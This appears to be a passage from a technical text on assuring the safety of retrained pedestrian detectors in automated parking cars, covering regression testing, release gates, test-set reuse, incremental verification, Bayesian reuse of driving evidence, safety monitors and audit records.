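A non-inferiority test limits only the average loss, so repairs can offset regressions. For pedestrians close to the car, a team may want to limit the regressions themselves. If the new detector regresses on a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no regressions in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So if a team runs both detectors on 3,000 independent cases and finds no regressions, it can say with 95% confidence that the regression rate is below 0.1%.

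Statisticians call this the rule of three, because n cases without an event give an upper limit of about 3/n. One regression raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. For example, one regression in 3,000 cases gives a limit of about 0.16%.

Three thousand ordinary pedestrians are easy to collect, but rare cases take much more searching. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a team has to search about three million encounters to find 3,000 such cases, and more if some people appear repeatedly. The team can use miles driven by the old version only if the company saved the sensor data and can run the new version on it. The team can stage or simulate the scenes instead, but the 0.1% limit then applies to staged or simulated wheelchair users, and someone has to argue that real ones are similar.

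Labelling can cost more than recording. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this cost by running both models on unlabelled data and asking people to label only the cases where the models' answers differ. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the label cannot affect the comparison. In experiments with classifiers of text, documents and images, updates that needed labels took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case. For 56% of the harmless updates, the models disagreed so rarely that the method could rule out an unacceptable loss without any labels.

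The new model can only regress on a case where its output disagrees with the old model's, so labelling all the disagreements would reveal every regression in the sample. To apply this to a detector, the team would have to define when two sets of boxes disagree. It would also have to keep complaints and monitor alarms out of the sample. Balachandran warns that the guarantee fails if people choose a case for labelling because the outcome looked bad. Complaints and alarms belong in the release test as a separate check with its own pass condition.

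### Certifying each slice, with the old model as fallback

Zhang and colleagues turn the non-inferiority test into a procedure for releasing a model:

1. Keep an exact copy of the current model. Fix the slices, the scores, the largest acceptable loss in each slice and the permitted chance of a wrong release.
2. Create and compare candidates on development data, then freeze one.
3. Run the current model and the candidate on the same fresh test cases.
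4. Release the candidate only if it passes the non-inferiority test in every slice. Otherwise keep the current model.
5. Record the model, the test, the sample sizes and the result, including any failure.

If the candidate fails, the team may repair it, but the repaired version normally needs new test data.

The tests need no correction for the number of slices, because the candidate must pass in every slice to be released. Researchers usually apply such a correction when they run many tests, making each one stricter so that the chance of a false result does not add up. Here, if the candidate is unacceptably worse in one of 32 slices, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test in that slice and being released, however many other slices there are. If the tests were for significant harm instead, making each of the 32 stricter would reduce false alarms but also make the harmful slice less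 likely to be detected.

The researchers simulated both rules with 512 cases per slice and an accepted loss of 2 points. The harmful model lost 2.2 points in one slice and improved in any other slices. The safe model gained 1 point in every slice.

| Number of slices | Harmful model released if no significant harm | Harmful model released if non-inferior | Safe model released if non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
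| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

The harmful model was only just over the limit, and a rule that tests for significant harm would catch a much worse model more often. The last column matters at least as much to a working team. With 32 slices, the non-inferiority test rejected a model that was better on every slice three times out of four, because a chance failure on one slice was enough to reject it. With 2,048 cases per slice, the safe model passed almost every time.

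Testing several candidates requires a correction to the significance level. When the researchers tested 100 harmful candidates at the usual 5% level and released any that passed, they released at least one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

Another experiment applied the procedure to real images of handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice. The test rejected the candidate in all ten runs, including five in which further training had improved average accuracy. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images, so with an accepted loss of 3 percentage points, a candidate would have had to beat the old model by about 38 points to pass. That was impossible because the old model was already right more than 90% of the time. Just reducing the statistical uncertainty to 3 points would have required about 6,658 images per digit.

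That number is so large partly because the test allowed for the two models differing on every image. Suppose instead that two detectors are equally good overall, but one is right and the other wrong on 1.7% of pedestrians, as in the opening example. By the usual approximation, a paired test then needs about 4,200 cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of half a percentage point. The more cautious method would need about 240,000 just to reduce its uncertainty to half a percentage point.

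The procedure limits only the average loss in each slice, so some cases in a passing slice can still get worse. It also cannot protect a group that nobody has defined as a slice. Small losses can accumulate across updates, so ten successive updates that each lose half a point may all pass while the detector gets 5 points worse. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as the current one would prevent this.

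The chance of a wrong release also accumulates across updates. Balachandran divides a fixed total chance among all future updates, giving the k-th update a share proportional to 1/k². If the total is 5%, the first update gets about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so later updates need somewhat more evidence.

Keeping the old model is safer than deploying a replacement that failed the test, but it doesn't fix the problem that prompted the retraining. In the parking example, the old detector still misses cows, so the team has to deal with that another way, for instance by restricting the cars to enclosed garages.

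### Improvements that are only luck

A team rarely trains a single candidate. It tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score, which is partly the best model and partly the luckiest. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes an acceptance gate for this situation. The gate uses one set of labelled data for both choosing and judging, but never uses the same case for both at the same time:

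1. Divide 1,800 labelled cases into three parts of 600.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidate settings on two of the parts, and measure its gain over the current model on the remaining part.
3. Repeat until each part has served once for judging, and combine the results. Statisticians call this cross-fitting.
4. Draw 20,000 random resamples of the combined results, calculate the gain in each, and take the value that 95% of them exceed.
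5. Accept the update only if this lower value is above a margin of 0.005, or half a point on the score.

After accepting a group of settings, the program chooses settings again using all 1,800 cases and deploys those, which may differ slightly from the ones it evaluated.

Sunaryono compared the BRIDGE gate with a simple rule that accepts any update that scores better on the data used to choose it, then used separate data to check which accepted updates were real improvements. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of the updates accepted by the simple rule brought no improvement, compared with 1.1% for BRIDGE. Most of the simple rule's mistakes were updates with small apparent gains. Across five collections of data, between 38% and 64% of accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less brought no improvement.

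The lower bound contributed most. Adding it alone to the simple rule cut the 19.1% to 7.0%, compared with 10.2% for the margin alone and 10.8% for cross-fitting alone. One version of an ordinary split of the labelled data, with part reserved for judging, did almost as well (1.3%) as the full gate, but it accepted only 14 updates per 100 decisions, while BRIDGE accepted 26.

BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions on the new datasets, the simple rule accepted about 60 updates with a real gain of more than half a point, and BRIDGE accepted 25. This may be acceptable for a safety-critical detector, unless a rejected update would have fixed a dangerous failure.

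The tests covered general and clinical prediction from tables of data, not driving perception, and Sunaryono leaves raw images to future work. The gate also uses a single overall score, so an update could pass it and still harm wheelchair users. The result depends heavily on which score is chosen. In the clinical tests, one measure counted a true positive as worth four false positives. None of the accepted updates was a false improvement by that measure, but together they raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, with 91 more true positives and 197 more false ones. A parking detector that found more pedestrians but also braked for shadows could pass in the same way.

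### How a test set wears out

A sealed test set is one the team keeps out of every training and selection decision. Each time developers change the model in response to a result from the set, some information about the set leaks into the model. Suppose a team trains 100 equally good detectors that each miss 2% of pedestrians, with unrelated errors. On a test with 10,000 pedestrians, each should miss about 200, but the luckiest will miss only about 165. If the team picks that detector and reports its result from the same test, it will claim an improvement that does not exist.

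The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes repeated use of a test set as a feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. The usual guarantees assume that the model does not depend on the test data, and they eventually become worthless as the number of dependent tests grows. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presented a way to validate repeatedly without collecting a new set each time. Later systems turned the idea into practical rules for releasing models.

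*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which one team writes the release conditions and supplies the test set, and a team of developers submits models. The developers learn only whether each model passed. After a set number of uses, such as 32, the system prompts the first team for a new test set, and the developers may use the old one for their own work.

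The pass-or-fail answers also leak information, but the amount is limited. After H answers there are at most 2^H possible histories, and a developer could submit a different model after each. The test set has to be large enough for the result to be reliable whichever history occurs:

n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in the measured accuracy and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. For 32 uses, an error of 5 points and δ = 0.0001, this gives 6,279 labelled cases. A single use would need about 1,840, and a fresh set for each of the 32 uses about 81,000 in total. But an error of 5 points is far too coarse for a pedestrian detector, and at 1 point the requirement rises to 156,955 cases.

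In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, also release only a yes or no. When a model is approved, they carry its error allowance over to later tests, which makes better use of limited data. In their experiments, this approach approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while still controlling the chance of approving a bad one.

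Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found the problem less severe in practice. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, they trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose training settings on the test data. This inflated scores, but usually by less than the variation between repeated runs, and it barely changed the ranking of the models. On the standard image benchmark CIFAR-10, choosing on the test data gave no advantage in 48% of runs, nearly always because choosing on a separate validation set led to the same settings.

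This is reassuring about ordinary tuning with 30 random settings and one overall score, but less so about a team that looks at individual failures and collects data to fix them. Once developers have seen which pedestrians in the test set the detector missed, those examples are development data.

Reporting a score for every slice also reveals more about the test set than reporting one average. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case the required size of the test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit that depends on the number of models tested. In their attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker falsely came first in 95% of trials on average when the benchmarks revealed results for each task, and in 49% when they revealed only new records in the overall score. The attacks took thousands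 of submissions, far more than a detector team would make, and nobody knows how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

A practical approach is to give the perception team detailed slice results from a development set but only a pass or fail from the sealed set. This makes repair harder, because developers won't know which slice failed. If they need to know, the custodian of the sealed set can tell them and replace the cases in that slice before the next attempt.

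### A release gate for the parking detector

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a new version may be released. For the parking detector that has learned to recognise animals, the team could write one like this:

| Check | Test cases | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Original finding | The recordings that led to the change | The detector finds the animal at the required distance in all of them |
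| Near variants | 300 new scenes with other animals, positions, lighting and backgrounds | No misses |
| Old failures | Recordings of every failure repaired earlier | No failure returns |
| Critical slices | 3,000 nearby pedestrians in each of six slices, tested on both versions | At most one regression in each slice |
| Whole system | Paired simulated drives with the old and the new detector | No collision that the old version avoided, and at 95% confidence less than 1 point more unnecessary stops |

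Detecting the cow in the original recordings is weak evidence that the new model has fixed the problem, because those recordings are probably in its training data. The near variants test whether it can detect other animals or only that one cow. As in the earlier calculation for dataset requirements, 300 scenes with no misses support a miss rate below 1%, but only for the kinds of scene the team sampled, so some of the scenes should show real animals. Retesting the old failures shows whether retraining has brought any of them back, and for these too the team should keep some related scenes out of training.

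In the critical slices, one regression in 3,000 cases keeps the upper limit below 0.2%. The detector in the opening example would fail badly, because its 0.6% regression rate means about 18 regressions in each slice. The team has to define "nearby" before the test, preferably based on the stopping distance. For more distant pedestrians, it could use a non-inferiority test with a looser limit.

The team should also calculate how often a good detector would pass. Suppose the true regression rate is 0.02% in every slice, a tenth of the allowed rate. The detector then has an 88% chance of passing each slice but only a 46% chance of passing all six. If the team doubles the test to 6,000 cases per slice, it can allow six regressions in each and still keep the upper limit just below 0.2%. The same detector would then pass all six slices more than 99% of the time. Without this calculation, a team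 might reject a good detector, lose confidence in the gate and start making exceptions.

The whole-system check is needed because a model can do better on fixed scenes without driving better, as AutoVLA's closed-loop collisions showed. The simulation should include the run-time monitor and empty scenes in which the car has no reason to stop.

The written gate also needs to state who holds the sealed data, how many attempts the team gets before it must renew that data, and who may change a condition. Any change should apply only from the next attempt. A pass would normally permit a staged release, not an immediate update of every car.

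A strict gate can keep a dangerous detector in use. If the old version misses animals and the new one fails the gate because of two regressions in one slice, the new version may still be safer. The team could restrict where the cars drive until a better candidate passes. If that is impossible, someone outside the development team should decide between the two versions and record the release as an exception rather than lower the pass mark, which would weaken the gate for every later update.

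## Reusing safety evidence after a model changes

The release gate described above checks a new parking detector on about 18,000 nearby pedestrians and a few hundred other scenes. The team may have much more evidence for the old detector, such as years of simulation, track tests and driving at real sites. After retraining, it has to decide how much of that evidence still applies to the new one.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write that assessors currently either apply all of the earlier operational evidence to the changed system, which can make them overconfident, or discard it all, which wastes expensive evidence.

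### Why old results stop applying

In conventional software, programmers can use impact analysis to trace what a change affects and retest only that. If someone corrects the parking fee calculation and the brake controller uses nothing from it, the old brake tests still apply. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with neural networks, where most updates alter weights in one or many layers. Everything the network calculates after a changed layer depends on that layer, so the trace leads to every output the detector can produce.

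Even when retraining changes a network's weights only slightly, the worst-case limit on how far its output can move is too large to be useful. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and retraining moves each weight by 0.001. The sum can then move by up to 1. If 1,000 such neurons feed the next layer through weights of about 0.03, the sums there can move by up to 30, and one layer later by up to 900. In practice most of these shifts cancel out, and the output for a typical image hardly moves. But the team can observe this only on the images it has, and the worst-case limit can't rule out a large change on the others.

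Retraining the detector does not change the brakes, so the measured deceleration remains valid, as do the checks on the old labels. Results that depended on the detector's output no longer hold, including its detection rates, the share of its errors that the monitor catches, and the car's record of safe driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires tests that support a reliability claim, such as that driving record, to use the same version of the software. According to this 2021 guide, data from earlier versions are probably unusable for learned components because nobody can explain what changed inside them.

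### The miles needed for a rare failure

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers in the United States. By the rule of three from the previous section, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show this with 95% confidence.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice that opened an investigation, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, 300 million miles would take 150 weeks, nearly three years, with no software changes and no fatal crashes allowed in that time. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles, or 237 weeks. The notice estimated that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles, and the flood recall of May 2026 covered 3,791. If weekly mileage grew in proportion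 to the fleet, 300 million miles would still take about 79 weeks.

Software changes much faster than that. Waymo began returning to freeways 38 days after the construction-zone incidents in the Bay Area, and its remedy included new software. At two million miles a week, a fleet drives about 11 million miles in that time. This urgent fix may not be typical, but a slower schedule would not help much. If a company released a new version every six weeks and restarted the count each time, each version would drive 12 million miles. Driving that far without a fatal crash supports a rate below one in 4 million miles, which is 25 times weaker than the target. With a release every six months, the evidence would still be about six times weaker than the target.

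The problem only affects claims about rare failures. If a minor collision should happen less than once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough to support that claim, and the fleet drives that far in under two weeks. A team can therefore re-establish claims about common failures by driving each new version, but it needs another kind of argument for rare, severe ones.

### Reusing a formal proof

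A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in the set. This can take a long time, and the proof holds only for one set of weights. Incremental verification reuses parts of the old proof when checking the changed network.

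*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes a method, developed for the FOCETA project, for reusing a network's safety proof after fine-tuning. The old proof includes, for each layer, a set that contains every value the layer can produce. To check the fine-tuned network, the tool takes the set before each layer and tests whether the new layer still maps it into the set that follows. If every layer passes, the old conclusion still holds. Each check involves only one layer, so the tool can run them in parallel.

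The same idea works when a finding widens the range of inputs. In one small example, Cheng and Yan widened the range of two inputs from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.1]. The old proof relied on one neuron never exceeding 12. With the wider range, a quick estimate gives 12.4 for the neuron's maximum, which is too high, but an exact calculation for only the first two layers gives 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

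They tried the method on a network that steers a one-tenth-scale car along a lane. Reuse cut the proof time to as little as 0.16% of the original, equivalent to six seconds instead of an hour. A failed check means only that the shortcut did not work. The new network may still be safe, but the tool may have to start the proof again.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues reuse a different part of the proof in their tool, IVAN. Many verifiers first calculate a rough bound on the output for all the inputs together. If that bound is inconclusive, they split the problem into cases and bound each one. IVAN saves the tree of splits from the old proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from what remains. In the best case, this cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On average, proofs ran 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for small networks that advise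 aircraft on avoiding collisions. The largest network tested had 9,508 neurons.

The changed networks in those tests were copies of the originals with less precise weights, which behave almost identically. In a harder test, Ugare and colleagues altered every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as starting over on all five networks. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five. A poor starting point only makes verification slower, because IVAN still completes a full proof for the new weights.

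Larger networks need statistical certificates instead. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins at least a proportion p of the time, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

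In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) extend the certificate to a modified network. They measure ζ, an upper limit on how often the old and new networks disagree on the noisy copies, and replace p with p − ζ. When they reduced the precision of the weights in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, ζ averaged about 0.006. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, that would reduce the radius from 1.28 to 1.25. Measuring such a small disagreement takes few samples, so certification ran up to 4.1 times as fast.

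Retraining can cause much more disagreement than a loss of precision does. The two separately trained classifiers from the previous section differed on 10.4% of ordinary images. If a retrained network disagreed with the original that often on noisy copies, the radius in this example would fall to 0.83.

*MUC-G4* (2025) extends reuse to compressed networks, including those from which engineers have removed connections. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) extends it to cases where the network stays the same but the property changes, such as when a team revises a requirement.

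Full proofs are still very difficult for large networks. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that methods which calculate bounds on a network's output could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real systems have millions. It is also hard to decide what to prove about a parking detector. Because there is no specification of what a pedestrian looks like, most proofs about image networks concern small changes to particular images. Such a proof can establish that slight noise will not make the detector miss the pedestrian in one image, but not that the detector will find pedestrians in other images.

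### Keeping the update inside a certified region

A team can also certify a range of possible updates before it retrains. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this with a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region T of weight settings that contains the current weights and in which every setting θ′ meets a requirement on the old task:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

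Here φ is the error on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over all inputs of the old task, and δ is the largest acceptable average error.

They give each weight its own interval, so the region is a box with one dimension per weight. A program carries these intervals through the network layer by layer to calculate an upper limit on the error anywhere in the box. This takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. An optimisation procedure then widens the intervals as far as the requirement allows.

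After that, the team can retrain on any data and with any method, provided that the final weights lie in the box. If the box allows a weight to range from 0.35 to 0.48 and training moves it to 0.55, the program sets it to 0.48, a step called projection. A team with several requirements, such as one for pedestrians by day and another for pedestrians at night, can calculate a box for each and keep the weights where the boxes overlap.

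Because the team can measure the average error only on a sample, it also needs a safety margin. With N independent test cases, an error between 0 and 1, and a permitted chance β of a wrong certificate, the measured error has to be below δ by at least

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For 10,000 cases and β = 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million cases.

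The experiments were small compared with a car's perception module, so they don't show that the method would work for a full object detector. One network had two small convolutional layers and one further layer, and learned handwritten digits two at a time. In a larger image classifier, ResNet18, the researchers updated only the last layer after the first task. They also updated single layers that classified text from the fixed output of language models. The bounds on error become looser as a network gets deeper, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change.

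A box that protects the old ability may leave too little room for the new one. In one experiment with digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with a plain box and 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a sample of the new data to decide which weights most needed to change. A team adding animals to a detector could do the same, because it already has animal images when it calculates the box.

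The guarantee covers only the average error, so repairs on some inputs can still offset regressions on others. Separate boxes for critical slices would reduce this problem, but each additional box further restricts learning. The guarantee also assumes that the inputs stay the same, so it no longer holds if the team extends the ODD from enclosed garages to open car parks.

### Crediting the old version's driving record

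Bayesian methods can use the miles that the old version has driven, which proofs and certified regions do not. An assessor starts with some confidence in the system, based on its design and earlier tests, and updates this with the driving record. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on these probabilities, which the assessor can rarely justify in full.

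Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend, and uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply it to a self-driving car in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Before road testing, their assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 275 million in the standard calculation. With only 10% initial confidence, the assessor would need 476 million.

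Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles and the company releases version B. The assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A. The least favourable starting point consistent with this gives:

- 89% to both versions being 100 times safer than a human driver;
- 10% to both being just worse than a human driver;
- 1% to A being almost perfect and B just worse than a human driver.

If both versions were slightly worse than a human driver, A would have had a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality. A's record cuts the weight on that case from 10% to 4.7%. It leaves the 1% unchanged, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same record. The assessor's confidence in B is now 89/(89 + 4.7 + 1), or about 94%, and B needs about 19 million miles of its own to reach 95%.

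| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Confidence in B before it drives | Further miles B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | none |
| 99% | 94% | about 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, B needs far more miles than A did, even though B has A's record as well as its own. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence in A's design, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

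Adding more miles to A's record does not solve this. Even if the extra miles ruled out the possibility that both versions are poor, the assessor with 80% confidence would reach only 70/90, or 78%. By the same arithmetic, B needs miles of its own unless the assessor is at least 95.5% confident that it is no worse than A.

A more recent calculation gives a similar result for a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and a target of less than one failure in 1,000 traffic scenarios. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replaces about 120 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

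The result therefore depends mainly on why the assessor believes that the new version is no worse. Comparison tests do not give the probability that this belief is true. A test that limits regressions to 0.1% of nearby pedestrians gives little information about an event that should happen once in 100 million miles. Passing a test at 95% confidence also does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the new version is no worse. That probability has to come from expert judgement, and in this example, setting it at 99% instead of 80% reduces the miles required by about 150 million. The company has a strong incentive to argue for 99%, so someone without a stake in the release should set the probability before seeing how many miles it saves.

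Reusing old safety evidence also depends on how detailed the records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show when a safety monitor made an error but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A company that wants to use today's driving as safety evidence after its next update therefore has to record the type of each monitor error now.

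### An unchanged monitor that carries part of the claim

A retrained detector needs less new evidence if the safety claim depends mostly on other parts of the car. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend the Simplex architecture for this. A learned controller drives the car, a run-time monitor checks it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. If the team retrains the detector without changing the monitor or the backup controller, the proofs about the code of those two components still hold.

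The potential saving in test driving is large. Suppose the target is one unhandled critical error in 100 million miles, and the monitor misses no more than one critical error in 10,000. The detector may then make one critical error every 10,000 miles. To show this with 95% confidence, each new detector has to drive 30,000 miles without a critical error. A fleet that drives two million miles a week can do that in about two and a half hours. Testing each detector against the full target, without relying on the monitor, would take 150 weeks.

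But the team also has to show that the monitor is that good. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 critical errors, and the monitor has to catch them all. At one error every 10,000 miles, collecting them would take 300 million miles, as much driving as the team faced originally. The team might have to do this only once, though, and a simple monitor may avoid much of it. Zhao and colleagues note that a safety subsystem with a simple job, such as stopping the car, might not need machine learning, which would allow conventional verification. In the parking system, a distance sensor and a short program could stop the car for anything solid within 3.3 metres, whether or not the detector has recognised it. Engineers can check every path through such a program, but they still have to test whether the sensor registers everything that matters.

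The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the detector's errors. Suppose 1% of the detector's critical errors happen in low sun, which also blinds the monitor's camera half the time. The monitor then misses at least 0.5% of critical errors, 50 times the assumed rate. Unhandled errors occur about once in two million miles instead of once in 100 million.

A learned monitor can miss the same objects as the detector even if the two don't share a camera. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey systems that predict the consequences of their own actions. They warn that a model which both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions can fail at both tasks for the same reason, because the tasks share data and internal representations. Similarly, if nobody labelled animals in the data that trained both the detector and its monitor,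 both may treat a cow as background. Bensalem and colleagues recommend using a component's average error rate only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, the analysis must consider how the components behave on the same input.

Retraining can undermine the safety argument even if the monitor is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues point out that changes to the learned component also change the set of failures that the safety subsystem has to handle. In the earlier example, a team retrained only on errors its monitor had caught, and the share of errors the monitor caught fell from 80% to 29%. The proof that the monitor's code meets its specification was still valid. But the share of errors the monitor catches also depends on the detector, so the team has to measure it again after each retraining. If the new detector makes fewer errors, the team has to drive more to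 collect enough of them.

This measurement is harder than counting alarms. If the monitor lets the car continue, engineers can see from the next few seconds whether that was right. If the monitor makes the car brake, they can't see what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct the missing outcome in simulation, and caution that the answer depends on the simulator. The team can speed up the measurement by deliberately removing pedestrians from the new detector's output, but this tests the monitor against errors the engineers chose rather than those the detector makes.

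An independent sensor, such as radar or lidar alongside a camera-based detector, removes some shared causes of failure, including glare. It does not help when a parked van hides a pedestrian from both sensors. The backup action also has to be safe where the car is. Stopping is nearly always safe in a car park at 10 km/h, so much of the safety claim there can rest on a fixed monitor. On a freeway, stopping in a lane may cause a crash, so the backup controller would have to reach the shoulder. To do that, it must perceive lanes and other traffic, which usually requires another learned component.

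## Keeping records that an auditor can follow

Suppose a parking car hits a dog a year after the company retrained the car's detector to recognise animals. An auditor would want to know why the company changed the detector, what it changed, what it tested, who approved the result, and which version the car was running when it hit the dog. The engineers who did the work may have left by then, so the answers have to be in records made at the time.

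The auditor would probably start with the detector's version, because a company that releases updates in stages has several on the road at once. The log should record the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, as well as a name such as "detector 5.2", because someone could store a different file under the same name. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can check that the archived file is the one that was in the car. The auditor can then work backwards through the approval, the tests and the training to the finding that led to the retraining.

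### An invented record

The table follows the missed animal through such a record. The example is invented, including all dates and results.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding F-412, 3 March | In an open car park, monitor 2.3 reports something solid 6 metres ahead. Detector 5.1 lists nothing. The car stops and saves the sensor data from 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after. |
| Diagnosis, 6 March | Detector 5.1 misses the object again on the saved data. It is a dog on a lead. The camera is clean. The training data contain hardly any animals, and no requirement covers them. |
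| Hazard H-31, new | The car hits an animal, or a person who steps in to protect it. |
| Requirement R-14, revision 2 | Existing: find every pedestrian within 3.7 metres. Added: find every animal at least 30 cm tall within 5.1 metres. |
| Gate G-3, 20 March | Five checks, with limits and test cases fixed before the first attempt. |
| Dataset D-9, 2 April | D-8 plus 2,000 animal images, new labels on 400 old images, and 12 images deleted after a privacy request. |
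| Training | Code version c81, random seed 77, software environment E-5, starting weights from detector 5.1. |
| Candidate 5.2a, 9 April | Rejected: four regressions among partly hidden pedestrians. Weights and results kept. |
| Candidate 5.2b, 2 May | Trained with more old images of partly hidden pedestrians. Passed with monitor 2.3, using 3,000 new cases in the slice that 5.2a failed. Hash begins 9f3a. |
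| Dissent, 4 May | A test engineer objects that only 40 of the 300 animal scenes show real animals. |
| Decision, 6 May | The safety manager approves release to 20 cars, provided that the monitor stays on. |
| Release, 10 May | Detector 5.2b and monitor 2.3 go to 20 cars. Detector 5.1 stays available for rollback. |
| Later check, 10 July | Reviewers find 61 animals in the cars' recordings. The detector missed three, all cats, which become finding F-466. |

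The 5.1 metres come from the stopping calculation used earlier, with a dog running towards the car at 3 m/s instead of a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s. The requirement should include this calculation, so that anyone who later raises the speed limit knows the distance has to change too.

An auditor needs to see both the rejected candidate and the dissent, though the company might prefer to leave them out. If the records omitted candidate 5.2a, the detector would appear to have passed at the first attempt. The dissent points to a real weakness, because 40 real scenes without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 7%. The auditor may think that the manager should have waited for more real scenes, but can see that the manager knew about the problem and limited the release.

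### One version for the whole combination

The detector, monitor, data, labels and requirements depend on one another, so the team should give each tested combination a single release number. Each release should also include a history of the labels, because reviewers often correct a label without changing the image. If the team records only the images, two detectors trained on the same images with different labels will seem to have had the same training data.

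The release number also makes rollback safer. Suppose the team had adjusted the monitor to suit detector 5.2b and then had to withdraw the detector. If it restored detector 5.1 but kept the adjusted monitor, the cars would run a combination that nobody had tested. The team also has to restore any restriction that applied to the old version. Detector 5.1 misses animals, so a company that had restricted its cars to enclosed garages for that reason would have to do so again.

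### Working out what a change affects

Many changes are smaller than a retraining, and repeating every test after each one would be wasteful. Teams use change-impact analysis to find the requirements, tests and claims that need rechecking. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the claim it supports, the exact versions and conditions of the test, an owner, a review date, and the changes that would put the evidence in doubt. Depending on the change, the team may need only to record it, to have a person review whether the evidence still holds, or to repeat the test. For the parking system, a new camera bracket might call for a review.

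Such a register depends on people listing the right dependencies. Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often people leave some out. The researchers replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a step only if one of its listed inputs has changed. DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the reruns. But in 3.3% of the changes, it would have reused at least one result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This affected 31% of the projects. The researchers checked 40 such cases by hand. In 36, a dependency really was missing, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result.

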